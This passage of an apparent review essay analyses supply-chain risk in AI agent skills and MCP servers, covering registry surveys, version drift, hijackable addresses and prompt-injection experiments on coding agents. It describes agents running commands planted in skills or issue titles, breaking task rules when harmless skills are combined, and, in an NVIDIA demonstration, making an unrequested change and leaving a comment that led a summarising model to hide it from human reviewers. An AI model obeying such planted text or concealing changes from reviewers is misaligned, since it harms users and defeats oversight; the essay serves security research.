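MCP servers depend on a narrow set of libraries too. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 16,950 server listings from six marketplaces, removed entries such as placeholders and inactive copies, and extracted the libraries that the remaining 8,060 servers declare. Python servers often use pydantic to check the format of incoming data, and TypeScript servers use zod. Many servers make web requests with axios or requests, and Java servers overwhelmingly use the Spring framework.

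Guo and colleagues use Spring as their main example of a dependency whose failure could affect many servers at once. But only 126 of the 8,060 servers are in Java, so a flaw in Spring would affect at most 1.6% of them. JavaScript and Python account for 93%, which makes npm and PyPI the bigger concern. The libraries at the top of those lists also appear in other chains. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills whose dependency chains include axios, so whoever can publish a new version of it may affect both skills and servers.

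The applications that connect to servers also have shared dependencies. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), 81.1% of the applications it covers use one of the protocol's official development kits, so their users trust that kit's maintainers before connecting to any server.

### Reading the security figures

Jia and colleagues also used their graph to count the skills that lead to something dangerous, and those that do so only through their dependencies. They say in their abstract that inspecting a skill document alone is insufficient, and they support this with percentages as high as 98%. The percentages depend heavily on what they counted as a danger sign.

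| Sign | Skills that reach it | Only through dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that security companies reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13.40%) |
| Text pattern for running remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 (63.77%) |
| Text pattern for prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 (64.61%) |
| The axios package | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.01%) |
| MCP service with a reported vulnerability or malicious code | 29 | 27 (93.10%) |
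| Access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 2,600 (72.91%) |

Only the first row is based on reports of actual malicious skills, and its share is low. The paper at one point describes this share as 13.40% of skills, but it is 26 of the 194 skills that reach a reported one. Those 26 are about one in 55,000 skills in the whole registry. This could be an undercount, since the reports cover only what security companies had noticed. Some of the cases are real, however. Jia and colleagues manually found copies of a known malicious skill, `clawhub1`, in a repository where any skill that depends on the same collection would lead to it.

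The text patterns are a much weaker sign. Jia and colleagues searched for them with regular expressions, which match strings of characters regardless of what the author meant. Plenty of harmless software comes with instructions to download and run an installation script, and a skill that teaches people to recognize prompt injection may quote phrases used to attempt it. Jia and colleagues describe the matches as signals for an auditor, not confirmed vulnerabilities. One skill can also account for many matches. A skill for managing GitHub repositories matched the patterns for remote execution, and 44 of the 47 skills that reach it do so only through dependencies.

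The axios row counts skills that lead to the package, whether or not they would install a compromised version. Attackers have compromised axios in the past, but the row mostly shows that axios is popular and that other packages and skills bring it in. Jia and colleagues did find installation instructions that name no version, so the user gets whatever version is available at the time. The axios count also doesn't measure whether a program would ever call the vulnerable part of a package. The last row counts powers that many skills need for ordinary work.

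Someone who read only the root would still miss most of these matches, but the same would be true of almost any phrase, because the dependencies of a large chain contain far more text and code than the root does. The high percentages are good evidence that chains are long and that reviewers need to see all of them, but they are a poor measure of how often the chains carry attacks.

### What a registry cannot show

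The figures in these surveys estimate what an agent *could* reach, which is the first of the three sets of sources, and provide no information about the other two. An agent using `windows-95-web-designer` to build a simple page might open one of the three skills and install none of the 1,754 packages. The skill format doesn't make an installer fetch dependencies, so a reference from one skill to another matters only if the second skill is already on the machine or the agent looks for it.

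The registry graph can also miss links. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) defines a graph for a particular task and session, with an arrow wherever one skill's output affects another's input, use or assessment. Two skills that never mention each other can be linked this way because a user has installed both and the task needs both, so no registry could list such links in advance.

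Live services are even harder to survey. Guo and colleagues worked from declared dependencies and warn that these may omit what a server loads while running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that researchers have to probe live servers, because metadata and source code are not enough to show whether the servers check who is connecting and whether their tools behave consistently. It is also hard to find out which servers an application connects to. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, the most common name for the configuration file appears in only 30.7% of the projects that use such a file, so an automated scan can't rely on a single filename.

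Surveys of the same kind of item can differ greatly in size, depending on what they leave out. Guo and colleagues kept 8,060 servers from six marketplaces, while a later study by Li and Gao, cited in *Same Name, Different Server*, covered 67,057 entries from six registries. None of these surveys includes the private skills and servers that companies write for their own staff. Their chains may be shorter, or may just be invisible to outsiders.

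Surveys also tend to weight every item equally, regardless of how many people use it. This can change the result a good deal. On npm, for example, popular packages relied on half as many maintainers as the average package. Jia and colleagues do not weight skills by use, so their median describes a typical skill file on GitHub, and the chain behind a typical installation could be longer or shorter.

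Estimating risk from reachable text also requires knowing how readily an agent follows a given path from skill to skill and how much harm results if it does. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* models these two quantities separately. Both depend on the agent's model, the task and the session, so measuring them requires running agents.

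## How sources change after they are approved

A user's approval, like a registry survey, covers content as it was on a single day. Someone who installs the release-notes skill in March may read every file in it first, but in June the agent reads whatever the skill's names and addresses lead to at that time. If c(x, t) is the content that item *x* delivers at time *t*, the user approved c(x, t₀) and the agent later acts on c(x, t₁). The item has drifted if the two differ while its name stays the same.

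How soon a change reaches the agent depends on the kind of link. A copied skill folder stays the same until someone updates it, but a hosted server or web page can change between two calls in one session. Approving a name fixes only where the agent looks, and whoever controls that location can change what the agent finds there. These changes are usually ordinary maintenance, but the email server postmark-mcp became malicious in a later release.

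### The MCP registry census

Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (September 2026), a census of the public MCP registry, is the largest comparison of versions. In August, the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest of which was eleven months old. Only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version could show a change.

Kraishan compared each version with the next and looked at three fields: the description, the packages, and the remote endpoints (the addresses at which hosted servers answer calls). A change is additive if the server offers something new alongside the old, and breaking if it withdraws a package or endpoint. It is silent if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one field, and 40.6% made at least one silent change. Additive changes affected 21.0% and breaking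 changes 15.7%. The most common changes, along with endpoint moves, were these:

| Change | Class | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | Silent | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | Additive | 991 | 11.1% |
| Endpoint added | Additive | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package withdrawn | Breaking | 840 | 9.4% |
| Endpoint withdrawn | Breaking | 586 | 6.6% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | Silent | 370 | 4.2% |

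The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers in this group had a rewritten description. The description field is also limited to 100 characters, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), a study of the same registry. It is a catalogue entry, separate from the tool descriptions that a server sends to the model.

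The census can't detect the changes that matter most to an agent. Because the registry doesn't record tool definitions, an operator could rewrite every tool description that the model reads without changing any of the 72,606 records. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as they stood at one time. The census also can't detect changes in code. The other 4,353 servers with several versions released updates that left all three fields the same but presumably changed something else.

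The 370 servers that moved to another host deserve more attention than the rewritten descriptions, because whoever runs the new host can send the agent any text. The protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server of the move. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine migrations, which seems right, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover. The 4.2% may understate how common moves are, because only servers with a remote endpoint can move. About 36% of version records list an endpoint. If the same share of the 8,900 servers had one, about 12% of those would have moved.

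The number of users a move affects is hard to estimate, because a program that has saved the old address will keep using it until it looks up the name again. Until then, its user avoids the new host but depends on whoever controls the old one.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. But the count appears to start at first publication. If so, the conclusion holds only for someone who installed the server on the day it came out. Many of these early changes are probably developers fixing mistakes before anyone has installed the server.

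### Drift and weak code

Kraishan also collected source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it with 31 text patterns for eight classes of weakness. The scanner reported at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of them, most often a server open to the network without authentication. Among the 6,699 servers with both source code and several versions, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, so if 7% of the servers without silent drift had a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 18% of those with it did.

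Many of the scanner's findings are wrong. One person checked 294 of them by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any findings, and judged 165 to be real, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection. The same person read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found a real problem in two.

The pooled figure weights all seven classes equally, although some are far more common than others. Weighting them by the number of servers affected raises the precision to about 0.68. Kraishan's own class-by-class correction reduces the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. These corrections all rest on one rater's judgement. Written rules required the rater to count undecidable cases as false alarms, but nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

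False alarms don't explain the odds ratio by themselves. If the scanner is wrong equally often on steady and drifting servers, its errors should make a real association look weaker. The comparison's failure to adjust for size or age is a more serious problem. In Kraishan's data, larger and older code bases have more findings, and they have probably also had more releases in which something could change. A separate model, used to test whether popular servers are safer, adjusts for both but doesn't include drift. Adjusting the drift comparison in the same way might well shrink the ratio, though it is hard to guess by how much.

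Kraishan describes the design as correlational and suggests that careless maintenance produces both drift and weak code. The wording is less careful in the paper's conclusion, where Kraishan writes that silent drift "triples the odds" of a high-severity finding. The data don't show that any change introduced a weakness, or that the people who made the changes were hostile. The scanner found no hidden instructions in any tool description, but it would miss disguised ones, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories.

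### How long an approval stays current

Bharti followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, ending in late July 2026. Three quarters of the servers never changed in any field, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes. Similarly, the census found changes in 4,547 of the registry's 21,643 servers, or 21%. Its headline figure of 51.1% is much higher because it excludes servers with only one version.

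Of the servers listed on a given day, 11.9% changed something within 30 days and 3.3% changed their description. About 1.5% of servers changed on a typical day, which would add up to 36% in a month if changes were spread randomly across servers. Bharti shows that this estimate is three times the actual figure because the same few servers keep changing. New servers change most often. In one group that could be followed throughout, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth.

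Even if each item changes at a modest rate, a change somewhere in the chain becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. If each of the eight items behind the release-notes skill changed as often as a registry entry, and independently of the others, the chance that at least one had changed after 30 days would be 1 − 0.881⁸, or about 64%, compared with 12% for a single item. Skills, packages and web pages change at their own rates, so the 64% figure is only an illustration.

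Neither study called the servers to see what they return, but *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the servers' 59 tools (12%) stopped giving the recorded responses even though each server was pinned to a fixed version. Three of the seven changed after a reinstall of the same version, perhaps because the reinstall fetched newer packages from further down the chain. A changed response may also just reflect new data. With so few servers, the 12% is a rough indication at best, but comparing registry records could not have revealed any of these changes.

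### Skills and instruction files

Most skills have no version number, but those on GitHub have a history of commits, the saved changes to their files. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, sampled 7,959 skill files and found more than one version of 40% of them. They then compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 whose text differed. In 55% of these pairs, or about 18% of the whole sample, the author had added or removed a rule or procedural step that an agent is meant to obey. The true share could be higher, because the researchers counted files as unrevised when they could not copy the repository in time, and their classifier missed most lines that say what an agent must or must never do.

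Revisions can also extend a chain. In 12% of the pairs, the later version named more shell commands than the earlier one, and in 4% it named fewer. Some of those commands may install or run other people's software, but the counts don't distinguish them from harmless ones.

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits. Huang and colleagues found that 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other and that 58.5% of the skills had changed fewer than five times. They suggest that skill developers make quick adjustments after early use until a skill is stable. Wang and colleagues' data fit this less well, since 66% of their revisions came more than a week after the first version. Changes seem to come in bursts, some of them late. The larger study can't show how often skills in general change, because it included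 only files with more than three commits, which excluded every skill left unchanged since its creation.

Some changes repair security problems, which is an argument for accepting changes automatically, but users shouldn't assume that a security update makes a skill safer. Huang and colleagues used scanners from Cisco and Snyk to test 876 commits that were meant to improve security. With Cisco's scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15% of the commits and rose after 13%. With Snyk's, it fell after 11% and rose after 7%. It stayed the same after the rest. This is weak evidence that the repairs failed, because scanners miss real improvements as well as real flaws.

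Instruction files change as well. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues of 2,303 such files, which found frequent small additions. In Wang and colleagues' own data, 29% of the commits that revised a skill also changed a file that configures the agent, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, compared with 10% of other commits. Much of that gap arises because commits that revise skills tend to be larger. Among commits of similar size in the same repository, the shares are 23.0% and 18.5%. Someone who rereads only the skill after an update will therefore sometimes miss a change to the agent's configuration.

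### Addresses that outlive their owners

A listing can remain after the server or skill it points to has gone. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* reports that a scan in July 2026 confirmed 464 MCP servers on the public internet, and that 41.6% of them were missing from the next scan about three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily. In Bharti's data, by contrast, only 133 registry entries were missing at the end of the 89 days. The two studies cover different sets of servers, but servers seem to disappear much faster than their entries. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also found that 21,800 skills listed on marketplaces were no longer at the listed path when they tried to download them.

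An abandoned address is a greater risk if somebody else can claim it. When the owner of a GitHub project renames their account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but in some cases a stranger can register the old account name and recreate the repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this, and 121 skills in two marketplaces pointed to them. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. Seven is a minimum, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. They reserved the old account names to keep others from taking them, and they don't report any earlier takeovers.

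Web links carry a similar risk when a domain expires and someone else registers it. No study appears to have counted expired domains among the links in skills or MCP entries. The closest measurement comes from Maven Central, the Java registry, where whoever proves control of example.com may publish packages under com.example. The registry checks control only once. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, found that the domain ownership behind 15% of these namespaces had ended. In 214 cases, someone published under the namespace after the domain had been re-registered. The publisher could be the new owner or the old one, who keeps the right to publish.

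The MCP registry also ties names to GitHub accounts or domains, and about 28% are tied to a domain, according to Bharti. During the 89 days, names disappeared and came back 778 times, and in 43 of those cases the entry had changed. Technical faults probably caused most of the gaps, but the data don't record who owned a name before and after each one.

Some references point to names that nobody owns. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt to help agents read their websites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes an analysis of 8,265 such files, 120 of which pointed to unregistered packages or domains. Some of these names may have expired, and others may never have been registered.

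A link may still load a page after the original content is gone. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), researchers refetched the web sources behind 6,156 citations. Of these, 11.0% were dead and 36.4% failed for other reasons, such as blocking. The remaining 52.6% returned the web's success code, but only 40.5% delivered usable content, since error pages and parked domains can return that code too. These were ordinary citations, so links in skills may fail at a different rate.

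*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) points out that people keep visiting expired domains that they trusted under the old owner. An agent that follows a link in an old skill is less able than a person to notice a new owner, because the skill usually records only the address.

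## Experiments on whether text from the chain changes what an agent does

Researchers have to run agents to test whether a text changes what an agent does, because registry surveys and version histories can't show this. They ran such tests on a fairly large scale in 2026, both with skills written to be hostile and with harmless skills that handled hostile content from outside. Security companies have also published single demonstrations, which prove that hostile text can change what an agent does but not how often this happens.

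### Tracing a marker from a skill to a command

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, describe TrustProbe, a tool that tests whether text in a skill can steer an agent into a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a private file. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied skill revisions.)

TrustProbe searches an agent's source code for functions that perform sensitive operations, then works backwards through the calls that lead to them. It found 1,566 of these call paths in 11 open-source agents. For each path, a language model writes a skill with a plausible task, and TrustProbe adds a marker string that appears nowhere else. It then installs the skill, runs the agent in a fresh session and records what happens. A path is confirmed if the agent performs the operation, the marker appears in the operation's arguments,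 and the call followed the predicted path. If the attempt fails, the model revises the skill and TrustProbe tries again, within a limit of eight rounds or 15 minutes for all the paths that end in the same function.

The runs reached 1,150 of the 1,566 paths (73%), but the marker arrived in only 104 cases (6.6% of all paths). The researchers checked each of those cases separately for a harmful effect, such as a changed test file or a disclosed dummy secret, and found one every time. The skill's text made the agent run commands in 49 cases, disclose files in 27, and modify files in 22. The other six involved network requests or code execution.

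The gap between 1,150 and 104 is a reason to be careful with counts based on source code alone. Wang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith, an older tool that looks for dangerous paths in code, on the four agents written in Python. Only five of the 333 possible flaws it reported were among the 20 that TrustProbe had confirmed in those agents.

Wang and colleagues call all 104 cases vulnerabilities because each breaks their rule for text from a skill. Such text may reach a sensitive operation only if the software has validated it for that operation, the user has consented to that kind of use, or the software has kept track of where the text came from. This rule is stricter than asking whether the user told the agent to follow the skill. In the example the paper describes in most detail, the user does tell the agent to use the skill and follow its instructions, the skill supplies a command, and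 the agent runs it. This resembles the shared to-do list from He and colleagues, where the user has handed over the choice of task. Even if a reader finds the rule too strict, the measurement still shows that the author of an installed skill can often choose the command that the agent runs.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The agents ran with the most permissive settings available, nearly all without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can access). Under stricter approval settings, the attack still worked in 31 of the 89 cases that could be retested. Every agent used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, so the differences between agents come from their software and from chance. A model more likely to refuse odd commands might give a lower total.

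### The same text as a direct prompt

For comparison, the researchers removed the front matter from each of the 104 successful skills and sent the remaining text to the agent as an ordinary user message, with no skill installed. Only 33 of the 104 attacks (32%) worked this way. The lower success rate may seem surprising, since a user's message normally ranks above third-party content.

Selection explains part of this drop. The 104 attacks were included because they had worked through the skill route, in some cases after several revisions. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these attacks would have failed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. The researchers did not repeat the skill route under the original settings. The tool had also tuned the texts for the skill route rather than the prompt route.

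The approval tests repeated the skill route with stricter settings, so they give a rough idea of how much chance matters. In 71 of the 89 cases, the attack either worked again or left evidence that a control had blocked it. In the other 18 (20%), it failed for no visible reason. Chance failures at that rate would not produce a 68% drop. The clearest case is OpenClaw, the most popular of the 11 agents, where 22 of 24 attacks worked again through the skill but only one worked as a prompt.

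OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI account for much of the overall gap. Together they reproduced two of 36 attacks delivered as prompts, while the other nine agents reproduced 31 of 68, or 46%. The source code suggests a reason. OpenClaw's standing instructions list the installed skills and require the model to read and follow any that match the task. Kimi Code CLI starts the turn by telling the model to follow the skill the user invoked. By contrast, Pochi, which reproduced nine of 13, lets an ordinary message trigger many of the same operations.

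A failed prompt also doesn't mean that the agent behaved safely. The test required the call to follow the original path, so an agent that did something similar another way would count as a failure to reproduce. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to changed paths or arguments, not to explicit refusals. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent's software can make a skill's text more effective, at least in OpenClaw, but it doesn't show that models trust skills more than they trust users.

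### Published skills

Because hostile skills written by a testing tool may behave differently from published ones, Wang and colleagues installed 633 real skills on compatible agents and gave each agent a generic instruction to use them. These skills contained no markers, so the researchers looked for distinctive addresses, commands and file names from each skill's text and excluded any that the agent also produced without the skill. In 743 of 2,963 trials (25.1%), one of the remaining strings reached a sensitive operation along one of the vulnerable paths.

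None of this is harmful in itself, since a skill for deploying software has to supply commands and the agent is supposed to run them. The 25.1% is how often text from the installed skill, the root of the chain, ends up in operations where a hostile author could have done damage. The researchers traced only strings from that skill, so the figure doesn't cover text from anything it referred to.

They then edited copies of 15 skills that had used a vulnerable path, and all 15 became complete attacks. The researchers selected these cases, so the result can't be read as a success rate. In 14 of the 15, the edit involved a domain, web address or service endpoint in the skill. For example, the agent then downloaded an installer from the wrong place or sent its queries through a stranger's server. This matters for chains because someone who acquires an abandoned address might get a similar result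 without editing the skill.

### Known flaws in the packages behind skills

A benign skill can also cause harm if a package it depends on has a flaw that a third party can exploit. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in all 48,682 skills that the ClawHub registry held in March 2026, excluding deliberately malicious ones. The attacker they consider controls only outside content, such as a web page or an email, and must get text from it through the agent to a weak point in someone else's code.

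Most skills on ClawHub declare no packages. Of the 3,128 skills whose exact package versions could be determined, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. Those skills make up 3.2% of the registry.

For 78.3% of the 1,555, at least one of the vulnerabilities was already public when the author published the skill. For versions that an author had pinned, the figure falls to 57.1%, which is a safer basis because the scanner chose some of the other versions. In npm, by contrast, an earlier study found that 93% of vulnerabilities had entered dependency trees before anyone disclosed them. Five authors account for much of the pattern in skills. They copied lists of everything installed on a computer into their skills, and those lists supplied 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable Python versions that authors had pinned exactly. One author put the same 127-line list into 40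 skills.

Few of these vulnerabilities are within an agent's reach. Li and colleagues counted 21,012 pairs of a skill and a vulnerability, and the skill loaded the affected package at runtime in only 24% of them. The rest were in development tools, test files, or packages that the skill declared but never used. The researchers then reviewed the code and found that input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in 47 skills, or 3.0% of the 1,555. Most of those 47 matter little. Three vulnerabilities account for 28 of them, including one that leaks a password only if a particular file exists on the machine. Only five skills had a type of flaw that the researchers considered relevant to agents, such as running code from outside.

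So the 49.6% is a poor estimate of the danger from accidental flaws, for much the same reason as the high percentages in Jia and colleagues' survey. But the 3.0% does not apply to hostile maintainers, because a vulnerability sits in one function, which the skill may never call, while someone who takes over a package can put hostile code where it runs during installation or as soon as the skill loads the package.

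Flaws in skill authors' own scripts were easier to exploit than flaws in packages. The researchers confirmed that in 315 skills, the agent's input could reach a command or be run as code. In a sandbox, they exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skill authors' code and none of 14 in packages. They also checked all 36 skills that had both kinds of flaw and found none in which the flaw in the author's code gave access to the one in the package. One skill in the study sends passages from an e-book to a language model, asks it to write a small program for finding the chapters, and runs the result. Text hidden in the book could change that program and give a malicious author a route to the reader's computer, even if nobody else in the chain meant any harm.

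### A stranger's text in a live agent

A sandbox test passes the hostile input directly to the skill, but a real agent might rewrite it, quote it safely, or never call the skill. Li and colleagues therefore ran a live agent on 200 skills, sampled from those their scanner had flagged for flaws in the skills' own code. They planted a harmless test command in a field of the outside content, then made three attempts with an added instruction to pass the field on unchanged and three without it.

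In the release-notes example, a stranger posts an issue with a command planted in its title, and the agent passes the title to the changelog skill's script. The script may handle the title carelessly and run the command. Even if the script is flawless, the command may run before the script starts, because the agent starts the script by writing a line for the shell (the program that carries out typed commands), and the shell interprets the whole line first.

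The agent ran the planted command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%), and in 95 of those it had put the text into its own command line in a form that the shell would execute. When the shell was replaced with a tool that passes the text on literally, the planted command ran with only ten skills (5.0%). A repeat of the original setup reproduced 92 of the 97 successes, so chance explains little of the difference. TrustProbe's comparison has no such check.

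The full results also show how little the quality of the skill mattered:

| Outcome for the 200 skills | Flaw confirmed by review | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Command ran elsewhere, mostly in the agent's shell | 31 | 56 | 87 |
| Text reached the flagged code, but a package was missing | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| A check in the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 | 18 |
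| The agent could not reach the flagged code | 13 | 54 | 67 |
| All | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The command ran in 59% of the skills with a confirmed flaw and 43% of those without one. An unflagged skill that takes its arguments from outside content might be no safer, but the researchers didn't test any. The 5.0% figure may be slightly low because they didn't install the missing packages and retest those 18 skills.

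The main weakness is that the agent used gpt-4o-mini, which was already old by 2026. A newer model may be more careful about what it puts into a command line. Li and colleagues argue that the shell path needs only an unprotected shell, which many agents have, but that seems to me to understate the model's role, since the model first has to copy the text into the command. In their pilot tests, gpt-4o-mini usually tidied up ordinary words such as the name of a city, and all nine attempts that relied on such words failed, but it copied web addresses and dates unchanged. A larger model, gpt-4o, refused text that was recognisably code. The exact rates probably won't carry over to current agents, but the comparison between the two tools should hold up better because it changed the software and kept the model the same.

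Skills can also suggest dangerous commands even when no attacker is involved. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills contain a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have one in a separate installation script. An instruction in SKILL.md has no effect unless the model acts on it, and Li and colleagues didn't test how often that happens.

### Three demonstrations

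NVIDIA, Mozilla and SentinelOne have each demonstrated a longer path on a popular coding agent. All three report a success but not the number of attempts, and none of the demonstrations includes a control run.

In the NVIDIA simulation mentioned earlier, a developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change a greeting in a small program. The project depended on a package that the testers had made malicious. When the package's code ran during the build, it detected Codex and wrote an instruction file, AGENTS.md, into the project. Codex read the file, made a change the developer had not asked for, and left a comment in the code addressed to other AI systems. A second model, which summarised the work for human reviewers, then read the comment and left the change out of its summary. Codex had no internet access at any point, so cutting off the network would not have stopped the attack once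 the package was installed.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the package could already run code, but argues that the agent adds a new kind of risk. For example, an agent can adapt a change to code that the attacker has never seen and submit it under a summary that reviewers rely on. The demonstration shows that this is possible, but does not measure whether reviewers would have missed a cruder change.

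*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a test by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs a package, which stops with an error message naming a setup command. When the agent runs that command, a script looks up a value in the public records of an internet domain and executes it. The harmful code is stored in those records, so it never appears in the repository, and whoever controls the domain can change it at any time.

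Hall and Engelbrecht describe the result as "three indirection steps" away from anything the agent evaluated. They also claim that no scanner or human reviewer would catch it, but that claim is too strong. The harmful command is not in the script, but the script contains a line that runs whatever the lookup returns, and a reviewer could object to that line without knowing the value.

It is also hard to say which text changed the agent's behaviour. The command appears in both the setup notes and the error message, so removing either one alone might have made no difference. This is the weakness of leave-one-out tests described earlier. A person who followed the setup notes would have run the same command, but the agent also treats the error as routine and fixes it without asking.

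In *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, Abutbul (2026), of SentinelOne's Prompt Security team, shows a developer connecting Claude Code to an unofficial marketplace and installing a plugin advertised as keeping packages secure. When the developer later asks for httpx, a common Python library for making web requests, the plugin's skill redirects the installation to a source that the attacker controls, and the agent installs a tampered copy under the usual name. The example code works, and little in the session would make the developer suspicious.

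The first item in this chain is already hostile, so the demonstration doesn't involve a distant, unseen author. It matters because the skill determines who the next author will be. The developer named the package correctly, but the name no longer determined who could change the package. This can happen again in every later session while the plugin stays installed.

Direct commands may be the easiest attacks for an agent to recognise. In another NVIDIA test, the coding agent Cursor blocked a command planted in an issue but installed a malicious package from a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

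### Skills that are harmless on their own

The experiments so far involve at least one hostile text or package. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could succeed without one by adding skills that each pass a security check. For example, one skill might collect materials for reproducing a software fault, and another might run a project's validation steps. With both installed, an agent may run unauthorised code from a stranger's submission, because the restriction on the materials isn't passed on to the second skill.

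The researchers wrote 288 business tasks with rules the agent had to follow, and gave agents a pool of 49 to 73 existing skills, depending on the field. They ran every task with the original pool and again after adding at most two or three new skills (up to 5% of the pool). The requests stayed the same and did not mention any skill. Across five models, including GPT-5.6, and three agent programs, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 35.02% to 58.45%.

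Agents broke a rule in more than a third of runs even before the attacker added anything. The increase is better controlled than this baseline rate, but each combination of model, program and task ran only once with each pool, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that the increase was only weakly associated with whether the agent retrieved the added skills. They traced some violations to material passing between old and new skills, but part of the increase may have come from other effects of changing the pool, or from chance in individual runs.

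This experiment supports the earlier idea of drawing a separate graph for each task and session, but it doesn't show that longer chains are worse. The attacker chose the additions to fit the existing pool, and the experiment changed the pool's contents but not the number of references the agent had to follow.

### Does distance weaken the text?

A sentence three references away from the root has to pass more obstacles than one in the root itself. The agent must first read it and then act on it:

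P(text changes the action) = P(agent reads it) × P(it changes the action, if read).

If an agent follows each reference half the time, it reads a document three references away in 12.5% of runs. If text planted there changes what the agent does in 40% of the runs where the agent reads it, the text succeeds in 5% of all runs, compared with 40% for the same text in a file that the agent always loads. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that an experiment should record separately how often the agent reads the text and how often the text changes its behavior once read.

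*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) comes close to this, but it varies how deep the planted file lies in a project's folders rather than the number of references. The attack succeeded in up to 38% of runs at the second level, 24% at the third, and 8.5% at the fourth. Agents reached the file most often at the second level, in 86% of runs, because the main source code is usually there. Once they reached it, they complied about 40% of the time at the first three levels and less often at the fourth. So down to the third level, depth mostly affected whether agents saw the text. The figures come from only ten repositories.

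*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) defines depth as the position, in the sequence of tool calls, of the call that delivers the planted text. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth call, but the tasks needed only three tools, and in most trials the agent never made a fourth call. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat planted text that it did read that late.

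Longer tasks may help an attacker. *WebTrap* (2026), which tests web-browsing agents, reports that attacks succeed more often as tasks become more complex. The paper suggests that an agent's judgement gets worse over a long series of actions and that it tends to continue what it was doing. An attack in a distant document could therefore be less likely to be read but more likely to succeed if the agent reaches it.

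Other work defines hops differently or measures only the first one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counts how many times a planted goal passes from one agent to another through shared files and memory. It models the chance that the goal survives to hop *h* as S(h) = S(1)pʰ⁻¹, where *p* is the chance of continuing at each hop. The number of surviving chains halves with every hop at p = 0.5, and about every three hops at p = 0.8. The same formula could describe references between skills, but the value of *p* may differ because passing on a goal is a different action from opening a link. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) deliberately measures only whether an agent clicks through to an attacker's site. According to the paper, what the agent does there is a separate kind of failure and would depend on how inventive the attacker was.

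The evidence here on the effect of distance is indirect, because none of these experiments puts the same text one, two and three references away from an installed skill and compares the results. Such a test would also need to record whether the agent opened each document, and to repeat the runs without the text. A test like this may well exist, since the field publishes quickly.

Distance along the chain should matter much less on the code route. An installer fetches a package's dependencies without asking the model to choose each one, so code three steps down can reach the machine without persuading the model. That code can also put text at the top of the chain, as the package in the NVIDIA simulation did with its AGENTS.md file. The number of links between the developer and the file's author then no longer offered any protection.

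### Does it matter who the text claims to come from?

An agent could treat the same sentence differently depending on whether it came from a well-known company, an unknown developer or the user. None of the experiments above tests this cleanly, by keeping the text and its position the same and changing only the named author.

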